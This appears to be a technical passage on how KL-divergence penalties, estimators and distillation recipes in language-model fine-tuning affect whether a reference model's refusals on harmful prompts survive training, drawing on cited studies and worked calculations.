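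The Jensen–Shannon figure makes that penalty look much safer than it is. Each threshold guarantees collapse, but collapse may happen before it is reached. Solving Huang and colleagues' optimality condition exactly for two outcomes shows that, under the ordinary Jensen–Shannon penalty, refusals have already fallen to 1% at β = 0.435. Part of the difference is scale, since this divergence needs four times the β to resist a small drift as strongly as either KL does. But even at β = 0.4, four times the 0.1 used in the worked example, only 0.66% of responses are refusals, close to reverse KL's 0.45% in that example and far below forward KL's 9.9%.

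The theorem shows that no fixed β is safe for refusals against every reward gap, but the same formulas show that for any known gap, some β is large enough. If a checker gives a reward of either 0 or 1, the gap can't exceed 1, so a designer can calculate the β required. A learned reward model doesn't guarantee such a limit, because its scores may differ by much more on some prompts than on others.

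Some training methods also change the balance between reward and penalty without the designer choosing to. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced with DeepSeekMath, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the standard deviation. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show that GRPO's penalty, the DeepSeekMath estimator, has the forward KL gradient (they call it reverse KL), and that dividing the rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight β by it. The standard deviation shrinks as the student settles on one answer, so the penalty weakens when it is most needed.

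For large groups and two possible answers, Vojnovic and Yun find that the better-rewarded answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²). At β = 0.04, then the default in TRL, a widely used training library, refusals could make up at most 0.16% of responses. At β = 0.1, their formula lowers what survives of a 99% refusal rate from 9.9% to 1.0%. The size of the reward gap cancels out, so a reward model that scores compliance only slightly higher than refusal has the same final effect as one that scores it much higher.

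### From the ideal optimum to a trained model

These results describe a student that has reached the optimum, but a short training run may stop well before that. Huang and colleagues sample 16 responses per prompt. If the student refuses 99% of the time, all 16 responses are refusals in 85% of groups. The responses in those groups get identical rewards, so GRPO doesn't train the student towards complying. If the student complies only once in a million responses, only about one group in 62,500 contains a compliant answer to reward. Forward KL's weakness at preserving very firm refusals might therefore never show in a short run, unless training on other prompts first made compliance more common.

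Even when compliance is sampled often enough, a high probability of refusing falls slowly at first. The reward's gradient on the refusal logit is q(1 − q) times the reward gap between complying and refusing, where q is the probability of refusing, so the gradient is tiny when q is near 1. In an idealised run with small steps, no penalty and nothing else affecting the logit, q takes almost as long to fall from 99% to 98% as from 98% to 50%. Someone testing the model early in training could therefore mistake this slow start for protection from the penalty.

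In other respects, real training can do worse than the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random choice of 1 or 2, with the same reward for either. At the optimum, the student would have kept the original model's proportions. Across several values of β and repeated runs, all but one of the students trained with an ordinary KL penalty gave only one answer by the end. Most settled on 1, which the original model preferred. The rest settled on 2, even though 1 would still be the favourite at the optimum. The formulas therefore don't guarantee that a refusal will survive training just because it earns the same reward as complying.

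A network also can't adjust each prompt separately, and Dymetman shows why that matters when β is small. In his example with five possible outputs, one candidate student earns the reward 93% of the time and is almost identical to the ideal distribution. Another earns it 98% of the time but is far from the ideal. If neither can be improved, the second scores higher on the objective once β is small enough. The same trade-off applies to refusals that share weights with the task. Losing the nerve-agent refusal on one prompt in 10,000 adds 0.00045 nats to the average divergence. At β = 0.1, a change that loses this refusal still improves the objective if it raises the average reward by more than 0.000045.

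In many projects the reward never scores a harmful prompt at all. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, study this situation for rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. They prove that, at the reverse KL optimum, the share of safe responses to a prompt changes by no more than

| covariance of safety and exp(success/β) | / average of exp(success/β),

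with both quantities taken over the reference's responses. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. If success means complying with a harmful request, the bound allows nearly every refusal to disappear. A harmful prompt that is absent from training falls outside the result, because the objective then contains neither a reward nor a penalty for it. What happens to it depends on how updates made for other prompts carry over.

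Cho, Song and colleagues tested that carry-over on 1,418 harmful prompts. Across models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. In two models fine-tuned on worked solutions, it rose by almost 25 points. The KL penalty is unlikely to explain the decrease. In the team's own runs, β was 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the largest, and at those values even a small reward for complying would have eliminated refusals at the reverse KL optimum. A more plausible explanation is that the reward did not concern harmful requests and training stopped early.

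The average also includes models specialised for mathematics that already had weak safeguards, one of which gave harmful answers to 63% of the largest prompt set before training. The aligned models did less well. On the same 1,000 prompts, the share of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 14.3% to 17.1%, which could be chance. After training on a reward that scored only mathematics, the share from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, well beyond the sampling error.

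## What changes when the penalty covers the whole response instead of each token?

So far, we have treated refusing and complying as single outcomes with one probability each, but a language model produces both as sequences of tokens. If prefixes are sampled from the distribution the KL averages over, the token-level penalties add up, on average, to the sequence-level penalty. Even so, the two can affect training very differently.

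### The same value, by the chain rule

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio between student and reference is a sum over positions t:

ln( student(y) / reference(y) ) = Σ ln( student(yₜ | hₜ) / reference(yₜ | hₜ) ),

where yₜ is the token at position t and hₜ is the prefix before it. Sequence-level reverse KL is the average of the left side over responses that the student writes. The right side can be averaged in two steps, first over the token yₜ with its prefix fixed, and then over prefixes. The first step turns each log ratio into a reverse KL between two next-token distributions, which gives

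KL(student ‖ reference) over responses = average of Σ KL( student(· | hₜ) ‖ reference(· | hₜ) ), over prefixes the student writes.

The same argument works for forward KL if the prefixes are sampled from the reference. In both cases, the prefixes have to come from the distribution the KL averages over. Forward KL computed on the student's own prefixes still measures disagreement, but summing it over tokens does not give a KL between whole responses in either direction.

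Suppose that on some prompt the reference starts to comply 1% of the time and the student 10%. After a refusing opening, the two models continue identically. After a compliant opening, the reference would usually go on to refuse while the student gives the answer, and the divergence over the rest of the response is 20 nats. The first position contributes 0.144 nats of reverse KL. The later positions contribute 20 nats on the 10% of student responses that open with compliance, or 2 nats on average. The total is 2.144 nats, whether the software adds up positions or compares whole responses.

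### Two gradients

When the student changes its probabilities at one position, it changes the divergence there and also how often it reaches each later prefix. A token-level penalty counts only the first effect. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, set the two gradients side by side. If ρₜ is the log ratio ln(student/reference) of the token sampled at position t, and T is the last position, the gradients are the averages, over the student's responses, of

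sequence level: Σ ( ρₜ + ρₜ₊₁ + … + ρ_T ) · ∇ ln student(yₜ | hₜ)

token level: Σ ρₜ · ∇ ln student(yₜ | hₜ).

Here ∇ ln student(yₜ | hₜ) is the direction of change in the weights that makes token yₜ more likely. The sequence-level gradient multiplies each token's direction by the sum of its own log ratio and those of all later tokens. Earlier log ratios drop out because a token cannot affect what came before it.

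In the example, the token-level penalty rises with the probability of a compliant opening at the rate

ln(0.1/0.01) − ln(0.9/0.99) = 2.303 + 0.095 ≈ 2.4.

The sequence-level penalty also counts the 20 nats of later divergence that follow each extra compliant opening, so its slope is 22.4. It therefore pushes against the compliant opening about nine times as strongly as the per-token penalty does.

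That advantage depends entirely on what the reference would do after such an opening. If it would go on to answer just as the student does, there is no later divergence, both slopes are 2.4, and the sequence-level penalty adds nothing. This case is often the realistic one, because refusals depend largely on their opening tokens.

It can even push the wrong way. With two kinds of opening, the slope is

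2.4 + (later divergence after complying) − (later divergence after refusing).

If fine-tuning has changed how the student words its refusals, by a divergence of 5 nats, but has left its compliant answers as the reference would write them, the slope becomes −2.6. The penalty then makes the student comply more, even though it already complies ten times as often as the reference.

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove the general form of this result and call it a future agreement bias. At any position, the sequence-level gradient equals the token-level reverse KL gradient towards an altered reference, in which each token's probability is multiplied by exp(−divergence after that token) and then rescaled. In the example with reworded refusals, the altered reference refuses 40% of the time instead of 99%. The distortion fades if training brings the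 later tokens back into agreement, and Strauss and colleagues find that sequence-level training tends to match later positions first. A task loss that keeps the later tokens different could make the distortion last.

In their safety experiment, the bias favoured refusal. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to match the larger Qwen3-8B, which refused 17.5% of the benign requests in the WildJailbreak dataset. The student trained at the sequence level refused nearly all of them, while students trained at the token level did not have this problem. A likely reason is that refusals are short and formulaic. If the models differ by 0.01 nats per token, the penalty is 3 nats for a 300-token answer but only 0.3 for a 30-token refusal. The same bias would help preserve refusals on harmful prompts, so a developer who tested only those could mistake a general tendency to refuse for a well-preserved safeguard.

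This affects a student less at first if it starts as a copy of the reference. For a small change in the weights, a token's log ratio grows in proportion to the change, but the later divergence grows with the square of the change, so the extra term starts out negligible. It matters sooner in long responses because the divergence adds up across positions. At 0.01 nats per position, log ratios are about 0.14 in size, but the total divergence over 200 positions is 2 nats.

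For forward KL on text that the reference wrote, the token-level and sequence-level gradients are the same, because the student's probabilities don't affect which prefixes a frozen reference writes. The choice between them matters only when the student writes the prefixes.

### Is the full gradient worth its noise?

Adding up later log ratios makes the gradient noisier. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that the worst-case variance grows with the fourth power of response length at the sequence level and with the square at the token level, so doubling the length multiplies the sequence-level bound by 16 and the token-level bound by 4. These are upper limits, but in a small simulated task the variance also rose as they gave later log ratios more weight.

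Experiments with language models disagree about which version works better. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match a 70-billion-parameter one. The full sequence-level gradient reduced the sequence-level KL faster than the best token-level version, and standard noise-reduction techniques made it faster still. The experiment fairly tests how well each gradient minimises the divergence, but it does not show which behaviours the smaller model picked up.

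Zhang and Ba argue for token-level penalties when responses are long and rewards are reliable. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. Across seven test sets, WARP, which uses a sequence-level penalty, averaged 10.6%, while GRPO with its usual token-level penalty averaged 31.2%. WARP is a different training method, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

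*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* restores the log ratios of later tokens within GRPO itself. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, this raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right to 64%, from 51% with the ordinary token-level penalty. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the chance fell from 47% to 41%. None of these three comparisons measured refusals.

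### Where the estimate goes

Software can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates the sequence-level KL from samples. The three estimators described earlier are known as k1 (the sampled token's log ratio, ln(q/p)), k2 (half its square) and k3 (the log ratio plus p/q − 1). Programs use them in two ways. Some treat the estimate as a fixed number and subtract it, times β, from the reward. Others add it to the loss and differentiate it. To see the difference, write k for the estimate summed over a response y. Its average over the student's samples has the gradient

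average of ∇k + average of k · ∇ ln student(y).

The gradient of the KL estimate has two parts, because changing the student changes both the estimate for a given sample and which samples the student produces. Putting the estimate in the loss keeps only the first part, and putting it in the reward keeps only the second.

For k1, the first part averages to zero, so the second is the entire sequence-level gradient. For k3, the first part is a forward KL gradient at each position, and the second is the sequence-level reverse KL gradient minus the first part. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) derived these results for k1 and k3 in *A Comedy of Estimators* and tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers k2.

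| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Sequence-level reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k2 | Loss | Token-level reverse KL | Not tested |
| k3 | Reward | Sequence-level reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | Token-level forward KL on the student's prefixes | Stable |

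Only k1 in the reward gives an unbiased sequence-level gradient, and only if the software credits each token with the log ratios of later tokens. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that many programs credit each token with only its own log ratio, which gives the token-level gradient.

With k1 in the loss, raising β adds only noise, which makes training less steady without keeping the student any closer to the reference. With k3 in the loss, there is a real penalty, but it is accidental, as Tang and Munos point out. It comes from the term p/q − 1, which averages to zero and is included only to make the estimate less noisy. Multiplying that term by any λ leaves the average value of the estimate correct but multiplies the gradient by λ, so λ = 0 removes the penalty.

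Putting k3 in the reward can make a refusal that the student has mostly lost even rarer. Suppose the reference refuses 99% of the time and the student 10%. A sampled refusal then has a k3 of 6.6, and a sampled compliant answer has a k3 of 3.5. Both are penalties, since k3 is never negative, but the refusal's is larger, so training reduces the refusal rate further. This happens whenever the forward gradient is stronger than the reverse one. If the reference refuses 99% of the time, that is the case when the student refuses less than about 16% of the time. If the reference refuses only 5% of the time, it is the case as soon as the student's refusal rate starts to fall. Shah and colleagues saw models collapse with k3 in the reward at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1.

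k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss, the other stable combination. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training subject for Qwen2.5-7B, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the unbiased gradient. However, k1 in the reward is also a sequence-level reverse KL, while k3 in the loss is a token-level forward KL, so we can't tell from this result which difference mattered. Tang and Munos found almost no difference between k3 in the loss and a correct reverse KL gradient when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model at β = 0.001. They suggest that the model stayed close enough to the reference for forward and reverse KL to agree.

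Even k1 in the reward can fail when combined with GRPO. In the experiments in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, training collapsed for all three models when the KL was subtracted before GRPO normalised the rewards. The paper's explanation is that normalisation changes the objective. For example, if 16 sampled responses earn the same task reward, their total rewards differ only because of the KL term. Dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up to a standard size, and β cancels out. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting an average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* normalises the task reward before subtracting the KL.

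All these results assume that the student generated the sampled tokens. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL when the tokens come from any other source. A developer makes this mistake by adding k3 to supervised fine-tuning and computing it on the dataset's answers.

### One sampled token or the whole distribution

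If the student now refuses only 1% of the time, a sample of eight responses has a 92% chance of containing no refusal (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). But the full next-token distribution at the first position always includes the exact probability of a refusal's first token under both models.

The sampled value of the divergence is also noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that the simple estimate can be negative, although the divergence never is. If the student refuses half the time and the reference refuses 99% of the time, a sampled refusal gives ln(0.5/0.99) = −0.68, while the true reverse KL is 1.61. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary removes this noise at a given prefix, as *KL for a KL* (2026) notes, though the prefixes themselves are still samples. This takes more memory, because the software has to hold a number for every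 token in the vocabulary, at each position, for both models. Zhang and Ba put typical vocabularies at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens.

For forward KL, a remedy that takes less compute is to draw the token from the reference. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* tested this by drawing one extra token at every position, from the teacher for forward KL and from the student for reverse KL. The patterns matched those from training with full distributions. If the reference refuses 99% of the time, the extra token at the first position almost always begins a refusal, even if the student would never have sampled it.

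Another compromise keeps only the k most probable tokens (this k is unrelated to k1, k2 and k3). An opening with 1% probability always ranks in the top 100, but it may miss the top 32. The result also depends on whether the software ranks tokens by the student's probabilities or the reference's. The student's top k may omit a refusal that has become very unlikely, and the reference's may omit the new compliant opening.

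The penalty also depends on how it treats the omitted tokens. Fu and colleagues keep the teacher's top tokens and rescale both models' probabilities to add up to one within that set. If the set contains only refusing openings, a student could go from 1% compliance to 50% without any penalty, as long as the relative probabilities of those openings stayed the same. Leaving out the rescaling can be worse. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the result is then not a proper divergence. If only refusals are kept, it equals q ln(q/0.99), where q is the student's refusal rate. This is lowest at q = 0.36, so training on it would pull a 99% refusal rate down to 36%. Zhang and Ba's version computes the terms for the top k tokens exactly, samples one token from the rest and adds a correction, which makes both the value and the gradient right on average for any k.

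The gains from fuller distributions vary a good deal between experiments:

- In Zhang and Ba's search task, replacing k3 in the loss with a forward KL over the top 32 tokens raised the average score from 34.8% to 42.3%. The two have the same gradient on average, so less noise probably explains much of the gain, although the learning rate also differed.
- In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), full distributions raised Qwen3-4B's two reported scores from 82.1 to 84.1 and from 57.3 to 60.0.
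- Fu and colleagues' top-k method raised an average mathematics score from 36.4 to 41.7. Most of that came from avoiding mismatches between the two models' special tokens. Masking those tokens brought the sampled version to 40.7, and a student copied from its reference wouldn't have the problem at all.
- *REVO* (2026) found no benefit from top-k over a single sampled token.

These tests all measure ability at a task, where the student often samples the useful tokens. It rarely samples a refusal it has nearly lost, so the case for using the full distribution at the opening positions is stronger than it appears from these scores.

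### Averaging over the length of the response

Many programs average the per-token divergences over a response instead of summing them. If a student's refusal rate falls from 99% to 1% and its continuations still match the reference's, the entire 4.5-nat divergence occurs at the first token. Averaged over a 200-token response, it is 0.02 nats, which a developer could easily overlook in a training log. A cap of 0.05 nats on the average would miss it too, because that cap allows 10 nats over 200 tokens, more than twice the divergence from losing the refusal.

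Averaging the divergence over tokens also weakens the penalty unless the reward is divided by the response's length too. The original GRPO objective divides both terms by length, so their balance within a response is unchanged. If the software instead subtracts β times the average divergence from a single reward for the whole response, β is in effect 200 times smaller for a 200-token response. With a reward gap of 1 under reverse KL, a β of 1 would then act like 0.005 and preserve almost no refusals, whereas without averaging it would have kept them at 97%.

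When refusals are shorter than answers, GRPO's division by length weakens the penalty on the opening as the student complies more often. With 25-token refusals and 400-token answers, the first position counts for 1/25 of the average in a refusal but only 1/400 in an answer, so its average weight drops about sixfold as the refusal rate falls from 99% to 10%. Meanwhile, any push towards compliance from training on other prompts stays as strong as before.

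## What have distillation methods chosen, and why?

Researchers have compared these options mostly in distillation, where a student learns to imitate a teacher, usually a larger model. The student typically starts far from the teacher and is too small to copy it exactly. The same divergences can anchor a student to an aligned reference, but that student starts as an exact copy of the reference, and only the new task moves it away. Arguments that favor a divergence because the student is too small may therefore not apply to anchoring.

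### Training on the teacher's most likely response

In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) compressed translation models in two ways. Word-level distillation trains the student to match the teacher's next-word probabilities at each position in a dataset of human translations, which minimizes a token-level forward KL on off-policy text. Sequence-level distillation aims to minimize the forward KL over whole translations. Summing over every possible translation is infeasible, so Kim and Rush used beam search, which extends several promising partial translations at once, to find one with a high probability under the teacher. They then trained the student on it as if it were the correct answer.

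For English to German, the teacher had 221 million parameters and the student 84 million. With greedy decoding, the student's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, was 14.7 without distillation, 15.4 with the word-level method and 18.9 with the sequence-level one. The sequence-level student's distribution was also far more concentrated, with its greedy translation holding 16.9% of the probability on average, compared with 0.9% without distillation. It predicted the human translations much less well. Kim and Rush suggest that the student did better because it no longer used capacity to model the rest of the teacher's distribution.

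The student became mode-seeking even though its loss was derived from forward KL, because the training data contained only the teacher's top response. A developer who anchors a model by training it on the reference's greedy responses also replaces the reference's full distribution with one response per prompt. For the drug question that the reference declines five times in 100, the data would probably contain no refusals.

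Searching for the most probable whole response can also distort the data the other way. In Kim and Rush's experiment, the teacher assigned only 1.3% probability to its greedy translation. If the reference's answers to the drug question are spread over thousands of wordings, each with a probability below 1%, and one stock refusal has 3%, the most probable response is the refusal. Sampling from the reference at its normal temperature avoids both problems because refusals then appear about as often as the reference normally produces them.

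### Reverse KL over whole responses

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *MiniLLM* that forward KL suits small students badly. A large model's responses to an open-ended prompt have more modes than a small student can represent, so a student trained to cover them all also produces text the teacher almost never would. They therefore minimised the sequence-level reverse KL on text generated by the student, crediting each token with the log ratios of all later tokens.

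This was hard to train. The gradient was noisy, the objective favoured short responses to the point of producing empty ones, and small students found repetitive strings to which the teacher happened to give high probability. Gu and colleagues made three changes:

- They computed each token's immediate contribution exactly, by summing over the vocabulary.
- They drew the training text from a mixture of 80% student and 20% teacher at each token.
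- They divided the credit from later tokens by the number of tokens remaining.

With all three changes, a 125-million-parameter student scored 24.6 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers. Its score fell to 23.7 without the exact sum, 20.4 without the mixture and 14.7 without the length correction. The reverse KL still decreased in the failed runs, so a developer tracking only that number would have missed the failure. With the length correction, training no longer follows the exact gradient of the sequence-level reverse KL.

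MiniLLM beat both of Kim and Rush's methods in almost every comparison. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student, GPT-4 scored MiniLLM's answers at 76.4% of what it gave the human-written answers, compared with about 73.7% for either older method and 79.0% for the teacher. However, MiniLLM changed the training text as well as the direction of the KL, so we can't tell from these scores how much reverse KL contributed.

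Gu and colleagues also checked whether reverse KL had made the student's output less varied. The share of distinct four-word sequences was nearly the same, at 99.0% compared with 99.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. They did not test whether the student could still give several different responses to one prompt, arguing that one correct response is enough for many applications. Their check therefore doesn't show whether the student keeps a refusal that the teacher gives less often than other answers to the same prompt.

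The capacity argument largely doesn't apply to anchoring, because the student can already represent the reference. The bias toward short responses could remain, since it doesn't depend on the student's size.

### Generalized knowledge distillation

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, turned the direction and the text into separate settings of one algorithm, generalized knowledge distillation (GKD). The designer picks a divergence D and a student-data fraction f between 0 and 1. (The paper writes this fraction as λ, which here remains the Jensen–Shannon weight.) Each training step then runs as follows:

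1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is at most f, take a batch of prompts and have the current student write the responses. Otherwise, take prompts and responses from a fixed dataset, whose responses may come from people or from the teacher.
3. At every position, compute D between the teacher's and the student's next-token distributions, and average it over the length of the response.
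4. Update the student to reduce this average, treating the responses as fixed text.

Over many steps, this minimises

(1 − f) × (average D on dataset responses) + f × (average D on the student's responses).

Setting f = 0 with forward KL gives word-level distillation, and f = 1 gives fully on-policy training. Step 4 applies the penalty per token even when the student generates the text. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this is simpler and more stable than MiniLLM, which must also account for how each update changes the generated text.

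They tried forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence with λ at 0.1 (closer to forward KL), 0.5 and 0.9 (closer to reverse KL). The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and most of the students had between 77 million and 800 million. No divergence was best everywhere:

| Task | Result with on-policy text |
|---|---|
| Summaries, sampled at temperature 1 | Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon with λ = 0.9 did best, forward KL poorly |
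| Summaries, greedy decoding | Little difference |
| English-to-German translation | Jensen–Shannon beat both KLs, by less with a larger student |
| School mathematics | Forward KL did well, and so did reverse KL |
| General instruction tuning | Reverse KL did much better than forward KL |

The benefit of student-written text was more consistent. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy GKD's gains over the starting student were 1.7 to 2.1 times those of the older methods, depending on the task. In mathematics, accuracy generally rose as the share of student-written text increased beyond a quarter.

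The summarisation runs are a poor guide to anchoring because of the teacher's temperature. To test sampling at temperature 1, Agarwal and colleagues trained the students against a teacher at temperature 0.1, which raises each next-token probability to the tenth power and rescales. If the first token decides between a refusal with probability 5% and an answer with probability 95%, the refusal's probability falls to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³. No divergence could preserve a refusal that the altered teacher almost never gives, so a designer who wants to keep minority answers should leave the reference at temperature 1.

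Agarwal and colleagues also ran one experiment with a teacher and student of the same size. The teacher had received extra training on mathematics problems and scored 20.5%, while the student started at 14.4%. Students trained on their own text did best and outscored the teacher. As in anchoring, the student was large enough to match the teacher, but it was learning a new skill, and the experiment did not test whether it kept its old ones.

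### Adding a divergence to a reward

GKD can also run alongside reinforcement learning, with the student maximising

(1 − α) × reward − α × (average D on the student's responses).

This is a penalised reward with β = α/(1 − α), except that the penalty pulls the student towards a larger teacher rather than its own starting point. Agarwal and colleagues rewarded summaries that another model judged to follow from the article, and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence with λ = 0.9. As α rose, the summaries overlapped more with human-written ones but gained less in factual consistency. Anchoring to the teacher also gave better overlap than an earlier method that anchored the student to its starting point.

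*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* recommends reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence with λ = 0.9 for combining GKD with a reward, because existing reinforcement-learning software already uses reverse KL. This recommendation is based on convenience, and the paper's reward experiment did not compare forward and reverse KL.

GKD's α also can't be read as an ordinary penalty weight. Near the reference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence with λ = 0.9 is only 0.09 times either KL, and GKD averages the divergence over the response's tokens, while the reward is for the whole response. For a 30-token summary, α = 0.5 therefore penalizes a small drift only as strongly as a summed reverse KL with β = 0.003.

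### An earlier version of the model as the teacher

In October 2025, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* set out a simpler recipe that is close to anchoring. The student writes a response, and the software looks up the probability of each token under both models. Each token then receives the reward

ln teacher(token) − ln student(token),

with no credit for its effect on later tokens. This is a token-level reverse KL estimated from one sample per position. Giving credit for later tokens did not improve performance in the company's tests. For a program that already penalises the KL to a reference, the change can take one line of code, which replaces the reference with the teacher. On-policy distillation is then the familiar penalty with no task reward beside it.

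The recipe also takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen team in which on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on a mathematics competition after 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920.

The company chose reverse KL because it is simple and fits well with reinforcement learning. It also calls reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low value always means behaviour that is likely under the teacher. That claim calls for caution, because the degenerate strings in MiniLLM's failed runs also had high probability under the teacher. A low reverse KL also doesn't mean that the student still does everything the teacher does, because losing one of the teacher's less common answers barely raises it.

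In the most relevant experiment, Thinking Machines started with Qwen3-8B, a model already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on internal company documents, either alone or in a mix with 30% chat data. The chat prompts came from a public dataset, and Qwen3-8B generated the responses. The company then trained the model from the mix further by distillation, using the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and only chat prompts.

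| Model | Questions about company documents | Instruction following (IF-eval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

No mix of documents and chat kept the model's original instruction-following score during fine-tuning, and neither did LoRA. Distillation recovered four of the six points lost in the mixed training, and the model's knowledge of the documents also improved.

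This is good evidence that an earlier version of a model can restore a common behaviour without erasing new knowledge, but weaker evidence about refusals. The student still followed instructions 79% of the time, so it regularly sampled the behaviour that the teacher reinforced. A student that refuses once in 10,000 responses would rarely produce a refusal for the teacher to reinforce. Thinking Machines did not report distilling the documents-only model, whose score had fallen to 45%, and did not compare reverse KL with forward KL at this stage.

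The chat data was itself an anchor to the original model, since training on responses sampled from that model approximates a forward KL penalty. To see why it fell short, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on only its own responses. Any useful learning rate lowered its instruction-following score, even though the divergence started at zero.

Sampling noise can explain this without any fault in forward KL, and the company also suggests it as the cause. Training on a sampled token y moves the weights along ∇ ln student(y). If the student is an exact copy of the reference, these moves average to zero over all possible tokens, but they don't cancel within a finite batch. The full forward KL avoids this noise because its gradient is exactly zero for a copy. The sampled reverse KL also avoids it, because it multiplies each move by a log ratio that is zero for a copy. A designer who wants forward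 KL can avoid this drift by using the reference's full probabilities at each position instead of its sampled responses.

### Does the divergence or the text make the student less varied?

The main recipes so far changed the direction and the text together:

| Method | Direction | Unit | Who writes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Rush, word level | Forward | Token | People |
| Kim and Rush, sequence level | Forward, using the teacher's top response | Response | Teacher |
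| Gu and colleagues | Reverse | Response | Student, with some teacher |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Either, or Jensen–Shannon | Token | Dataset, student or both |
| Thinking Machines | Reverse | Token | Student |

Only GKD varied the divergence and the source of the text separately. With a KL over whole responses, the choice of divergence determines the source, because the chain rule requires text from the model that comes first in the divergence. Zucchet and Linderman therefore define the loss token by token and choose the two independently. They measure the effect on entropy, the average of −ln(probability) over a model's next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

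For forward KL, they prove an exact result. A language model computes its logits by multiplying its last layer of activations by a matrix of weights. Suppose training has reached a point where no small change in the weights lowers the forward KL. Scaling that matrix up slightly multiplies every logit z by the same factor, and this can't change the loss to first order. Since the gradient on each logit is q − p, it follows that

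average of Σ (q − p) · z = 0.

At any one position, ln q is z minus a constant, and the differences q − p add up to zero, so ln q can replace z in this equation. Rearranging gives −Σ q ln q = −Σ p ln q on average. The left side is the student's entropy, and the right side is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL:

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + KL(teacher ‖ student).

Minka's two linked coins, described earlier, satisfy the equation. The target has an entropy of 0.562 nats, and the best independent model under forward KL has an entropy of 1.125 nats. The forward KL between them equals the difference, which is 0.562 nats when computed before rounding. The best independent model under reverse KL has an entropy of zero.

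Ordinary training on text minimizes a forward KL to whatever process produced the text, so by this result a trained model's entropy should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that the two matched closely in OLMo 2 models, both after pretraining and after fine-tuning. Once a model had been fine-tuned, however, they no longer matched on its pretraining data.

No such rule exists for reverse KL, but rewriting it shows what to expect:

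KL(student ‖ teacher) = −Σ q ln p − (student's entropy).

Minimising the first term concentrates the student on tokens to which the teacher gives high probability, while minimising the second spreads it out. The first usually has the larger effect, so entropy falls. If the teacher's probabilities are nearly equal, however, the first term hardly depends on the student, and the second has the larger effect. In a small simulated model with one weight matrix shared across many contexts, reverse KL lowered entropy unless there were too many contexts to fit or the teacher was too diffuse, in which case it raised entropy. Zucchet and Linderman never saw reverse KL raise entropy on average in their language models.

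One experiment compared the effects of the divergence and the source of the text by distilling three Qwen3 teachers of different sizes into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and for text from either model. Student-written text gave slightly higher entropy than teacher-written text, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. The low variety in the output of models trained by on-policy distillation therefore comes mainly from the reverse KL. Each condition was run only once, but the ordering was the same throughout.

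The effect can build up when the teacher changes with the student. In self-distillation, the teacher is the student with extra information, such as feedback on how to solve the task. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B this way on chemistry questions. Entropy stayed stable when they used an equally weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence and a teacher whose weights were a slow-moving average of the student's. It collapsed when they switched to reverse KL, and also when they used the current student as the teacher. A frozen reference can't lose entropy along with the student, but the problem would return if a developer kept replacing the reference with the latest student.

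The divergence a paper reports is not always the one its code uses, either. Zucchet and Linderman point out that the 2026 paper *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* reports using reverse KL although its code uses forward KL.

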